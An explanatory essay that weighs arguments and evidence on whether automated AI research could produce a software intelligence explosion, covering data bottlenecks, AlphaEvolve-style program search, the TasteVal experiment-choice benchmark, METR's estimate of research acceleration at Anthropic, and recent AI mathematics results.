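Many people in the industry expect the first stage to succeed soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that AI research is about to be automated from end to end. The second stage is usually part of a larger scenario called the software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term for AI that rapidly improves AI software, including training methods and data, without waiting for factories to make more chips.

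### Forethought's case

Forethought, a research organisation, looked for ways in which a lack of data could stop such an explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more of the same, such as more programming tasks at the current level of difficulty.
- **Quality:** a developer has data on a skill but needs better examples of it, such as an expert's solutions in place of a student's.
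- **Coverage:** the data leaves out a skill altogether. A company may have thousands of finished financial models and no record of how anyone built one.

Forethought concedes that all three could delay the first stage. AI has plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgment, and skills learned by reinforcement learning still don't transfer far beyond the tasks used in training. Developers might have to record researchers' screens or build separate training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

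Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter least once AI can do the research. Better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. Forethought is more concerned that some improvements only help in very large training runs, though it counts this as a shortage of compute. It says that if holding training compute constant would halve the rate of progress, that could plausibly prevent the explosion. MIT FutureTech found that most past efficiency gains came from improvements that only help at large scale, which makes this worry serious.

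The quality of training examples gets harder to improve once AI passes the best people. Until then, a developer can pay experts for examples, or have a model rebuild software that people wrote. After that, the AI has to produce examples better than any that exist. One way is to have the model think about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer quickly, much as AlphaZero trained its network to match the results of its own search. Forethought expects this to work but cost more.

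The coverage problem is the most interesting one because it comes from the same weakness that the second stage is meant to fix. Forethought expects the first AI that matches human researchers to do so unevenly, making up for poor sample efficiency with more copies and faster thinking. Such a system would understand the transformer because it was trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If it invents something just as important, no tutorials on it will exist. It could write a few papers about the invention and train its successor on them, but that is too little for a learner that needs millions of examples. So the AI could be worse than people at using techniques it invented, even if it is as good as them at using older ones.

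Forethought calls this a paradigm tax. A developer can generate a large and varied body of text and code that uses the new technique, or avoid that work by passing over promising ideas. Either choice slows progress. The tax disappears once the AI finds a learner that can master an idea from a single paper.

### Whether a delay at every step prevents acceleration

Forethought argues that these delays lengthen every step but don't change whether each step is shorter than the one before. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total stays under 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 months and so on, and the total stays under 36 months. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

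The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled with every step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each step in this example would take 18 months, with no acceleration. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new paradigm arrives without a human literature, so the second is no worse off than the first. That is reasonable for the literature itself, but the first new technique will probably resemble the transformer, so human text will still help with it, whereas the fifth may resemble nothing that people have written about. The handicap could therefore rise for a while before it levels off, and nobody has data on how fast it would rise.

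### Whether a learner found in a data centre would work outside it

A learner that an AI develops using programming and mathematics must also work in other fields. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human learning algorithm evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory.

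These examples are all successes, and an algorithm that worked only on text would never have become famous. Algorithms found by search have a mixed record. VeLO, Google's learned optimizer, did badly on models much larger than those it was trained on. Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning rule did well on games that were not used in the search, and it improved when the search included more kinds of environment.

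That last result supports the procedure Forethought recommends. Researchers would develop a learner on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as an unfamiliar game or a government computer system, and keep only what transfers. AI companies can test for transfer deliberately, whereas evolution never selected hunters for their ability to do algebra. The companies can also include a few real-world tasks in their tests.

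Such a learner would still need some data on each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience. It thinks companies that refuse to share what makes them competitive are a bigger obstacle. A developer could offer each of them a model that no other company may use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

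### Practice without a source of problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that an AI can't get good at most things without practising them, and that a data centre offers nothing to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An isolated AI would keep raising its test scores and seem to approach superintelligence, but the scores would become a worse and worse measure of its ability.

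Reed thinks better sample efficiency can't fix this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. For other tasks, the internet holds mostly descriptions of the work and advice about it. Training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion, but Reed finds that it isn't very good at playing it.

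Reed thinks simulation doesn't help much either, because an AI can't score a task it doesn't yet understand. He points out that the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for a product that no one has offered them.

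This argument is strong against the idea that a sealed data centre could produce an AI already expert at running a company, but weaker against the two-stage route, which needs only a good learner. A new employee also starts with no record of the job and learns it in a few months. Reed anticipates this reply and asks how automated researchers could tell which of two such learners is better without realistic problems to test them on.

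The dispute therefore depends on whether digital tasks are varied enough. Results from DeepMind's Adaptive Agent partly support each side. The agent improved with greater variety in its simulated world, XLand, but failed when it had to use one object to move another, which XLand had hardly prepared it for. If researchers relied on XLand alone, their scores would not reveal this gap, although a test in another environment might.

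The two sides also disagree about how long it would take to fill such gaps. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed said that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, an AI company would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and the delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said these environments depend on scarce human experts. Forethought's Tom Davidson expected money to solve the problem, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

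### Whether a poor learner can design a good one

Patel doubts the second stage for a different reason. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also takes it as evidence that companies pay to teach models to use Excel and make slides, which would be pointless if they expected models to soon learn such skills on the job. By June 2026 he was treating the question as open and had promised to return to it.

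Evolution is a counterexample to the general principle behind Patel's doubt, that a designer can't build something with an ability the designer lacks. Evolution can't learn anything within a lifetime, but it produced creatures that can. A designer can do this if it can recognise improvement and make enough attempts. An AI company can't make nearly as many attempts as evolution did, so its automated researchers would have to make far more progress with each one.

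The companies' behaviour is also ambiguous. A model that is good at Excel earns money now, which pays for research, so a company unsure when a better learner will arrive has good reason to train such models while it works on the learner. Patel expects systems that learn on the job, but thinks human-level ability will take perhaps another 5 to 10 years of gradual progress.

### Evolution with an informed source of changes

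A method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 shows how an AI can get more from each attempt. In AlphaEvolve, a language model takes the place of random mutation:

1. A person writes a working program, marks the parts that may change and supplies a scorer, which is another program that measures how good the result is.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and asks for an improvement.
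3. The computer runs the new program and scores it.
4. Good programs go into a database, along with some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.
5. The loop returns to step 2, often thousands of times.

This is evolution's cycle of variation and selection, but the variations come from a language model trained on human text. A 40-character line made from the 95 characters on a keyboard has about 10⁷⁹ possible versions, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model trained on millions of programs will suggest changes such as a running average or a different order of operations, and most of its suggestions at least run. In DeepMind's tests, results got worse when the model always started from the original program, so that improvements could not accumulate, and also when a smaller language model made all the suggestions.

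AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. It also rewrote part of the code used to train Gemini, the family of models that generates AlphaEvolve's suggestions, and cut training time by 1%.

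The number of attempts these searches need has been falling. AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, from 2023, needed millions of suggestions from a weaker model. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, needed about 150 to beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem about packing circles into a square.

Searches of this kind have found some better learning algorithms. In 2024, Sakana AI and university researchers had a language model propose loss functions for training other models on human preferences. One of them, DiscoPOP, did better than the standard loss functions on several tests. ShinkaEvolve found a better way to spread work evenly among the parts of a large network. In 2026, DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve methods that learn games such as simplified poker by measuring how much better other choices would have done. It produced a variant, VAD-CFR, that beat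 the best human designs on most of the games they tried.

None of these learns a new subject from as little data as a child does. DiscoPOP changes one formula in a procedure that people designed, which fits Byrnes's expectation that search would fill in parts of human designs. VAD-CFR works from a game's complete rules, so it saves calculation but doesn't have to learn from scarce data.

The loop could aim directly for sample efficiency if it had a suitable scorer. The NanoGPT Slowrun contest, which uses 100 million tokens of text, provides one for small models. A data centre the size of New Carlisle could run about 87,500 of the contest's one-hour, eight-chip attempts at a time, or 2.1 million a day, whereas Byrnes described a search in which each trial of a lifelong learner takes months. But an hour of training is too short to show whether a method would keep accumulating skills for years,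 and a trick that helps a small network may not help a large one.

### Choosing experiments

If each trial takes a lot of compute, it matters a great deal which ones a researcher chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments by separating that choice from the programming. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first reads the report and decides what to try next. There are eight secret tasks, such as selecting text for pretraining, and each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same tasks and programming assistant to 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

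The main measure, the multiplier, is the computing time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

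This is direct evidence against a simple version of Patel's doubt, because it shows that poor sample efficiency in training doesn't prevent efficient learning from experiments afterwards. Opus 5.5 needed far more data than a person to become a researcher, but it now gets more than a person from the same amount of computing for experiments.

Other results in Jaffe and Sherburn are less favourable to the second stage. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent gain is mostly in speed. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is the situation that worries Reed, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure. The models built their own tests, and the newer model built better ones. Models were also worse than the best people at noticing when an improvement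 was due to luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most used known recipes or combined published ideas, some changed an existing idea, and none contained a part that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs also found no inventions. However, the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to make invention worthwhile, so the test can't show whether models are worse at it than people.

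TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the separate skill of choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic had AI safety researchers compare research proposals and then asked models which ones the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, while the researchers agree with one another an estimated 77% of the time. This weakness is less damaging in the two-stage route, because people have already chosen the overall problem. But a search for a new kind of learner still involves many smaller choices about which ideas deserve a month of work.

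### Research speed at Anthropic

Laboratory tests can't show whether AI speeds up a whole company's research. From August to October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, based on an index that combines many benchmarks.

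That figure could be well off. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

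Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing and better software. If both used to contribute equally, and computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both labour and computing for experiments. In a standard economic model that weights the two equally,

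speed of research = √(labour × computing)

so tripling the speed with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine. Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises the estimate to about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The result is very sensitive to METR's figure. If that figure is 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives software research that is 1.8 times as fast and needs only about 3.2 times the labour. Either would be a large effect, and the naive extrapolation in Cotra's essay reaches superintelligence within a year.

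For the second stage, it matters what kind of progress has sped up, and we can't tell that from the benchmarks. A company can raise its scores by finding a better learning algorithm or by producing more and better training data. If AI has mainly made it faster to build training tasks, the pace of progress could double while models need as much data as ever. METR's figures are evidence for the first stage, the arrival of automated research.

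Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warns against reading too much into such figures. In a note on Anthropic's chart of how much work it delegates to AI, he argues that delegating tasks is several steps short of automating a process, and even further from an intelligence explosion. Some companies still need engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he fears that researchers who all consult the same models will have similar ideas. That would matter for the search for a new learner, because a thousand copies of one model may explore far less than a thousand people would.

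*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out his broader position, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities do. This could be true even if an AI company finds a highly efficient learner next year, so it isn't an objection to the second stage. Patel rejects the idea that slow adoption explains AI's limited economic effect so far. Borrowing an example from Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy quickly, and that an AI that learned as they do would fit in even faster. If Patel is right, poor sample efficiency causes much of the organisational delay, and the delay would shrink once AI could learn from less data.

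### Mathematics

Data-hungry AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics. Hall and Myers write that AI is now solving very complex open problems at a remarkable rate. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems. One solution disproves a conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. The other is a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it needs doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have, a property researchers had sought for decades.

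These results show that a system can find something people have missed without learning as efficiently as a person. The linear programming result is especially relevant because the discovery is an algorithm. The results also weaken the view that models trained on human text can only rearrange it, although mathematicians will argue about how much in each proof is new.

But mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Each problem already had an exact statement, often an old one, and a huge literature. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and without error, so the system can easily discard thousands of bad attempts. Reed's worry about tasks that nobody can score doesn't apply here.

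We can't prove that a learning algorithm will work in the world, the way we can prove that a linear programming algorithm works on problems of every size. As the bent coins showed, a learner does well only when its assumptions fit the world, and we have to test whether they do. A learning method that works on small networks may fail on large ones, as VeLO did, and the only way to find out is to run the large experiment.
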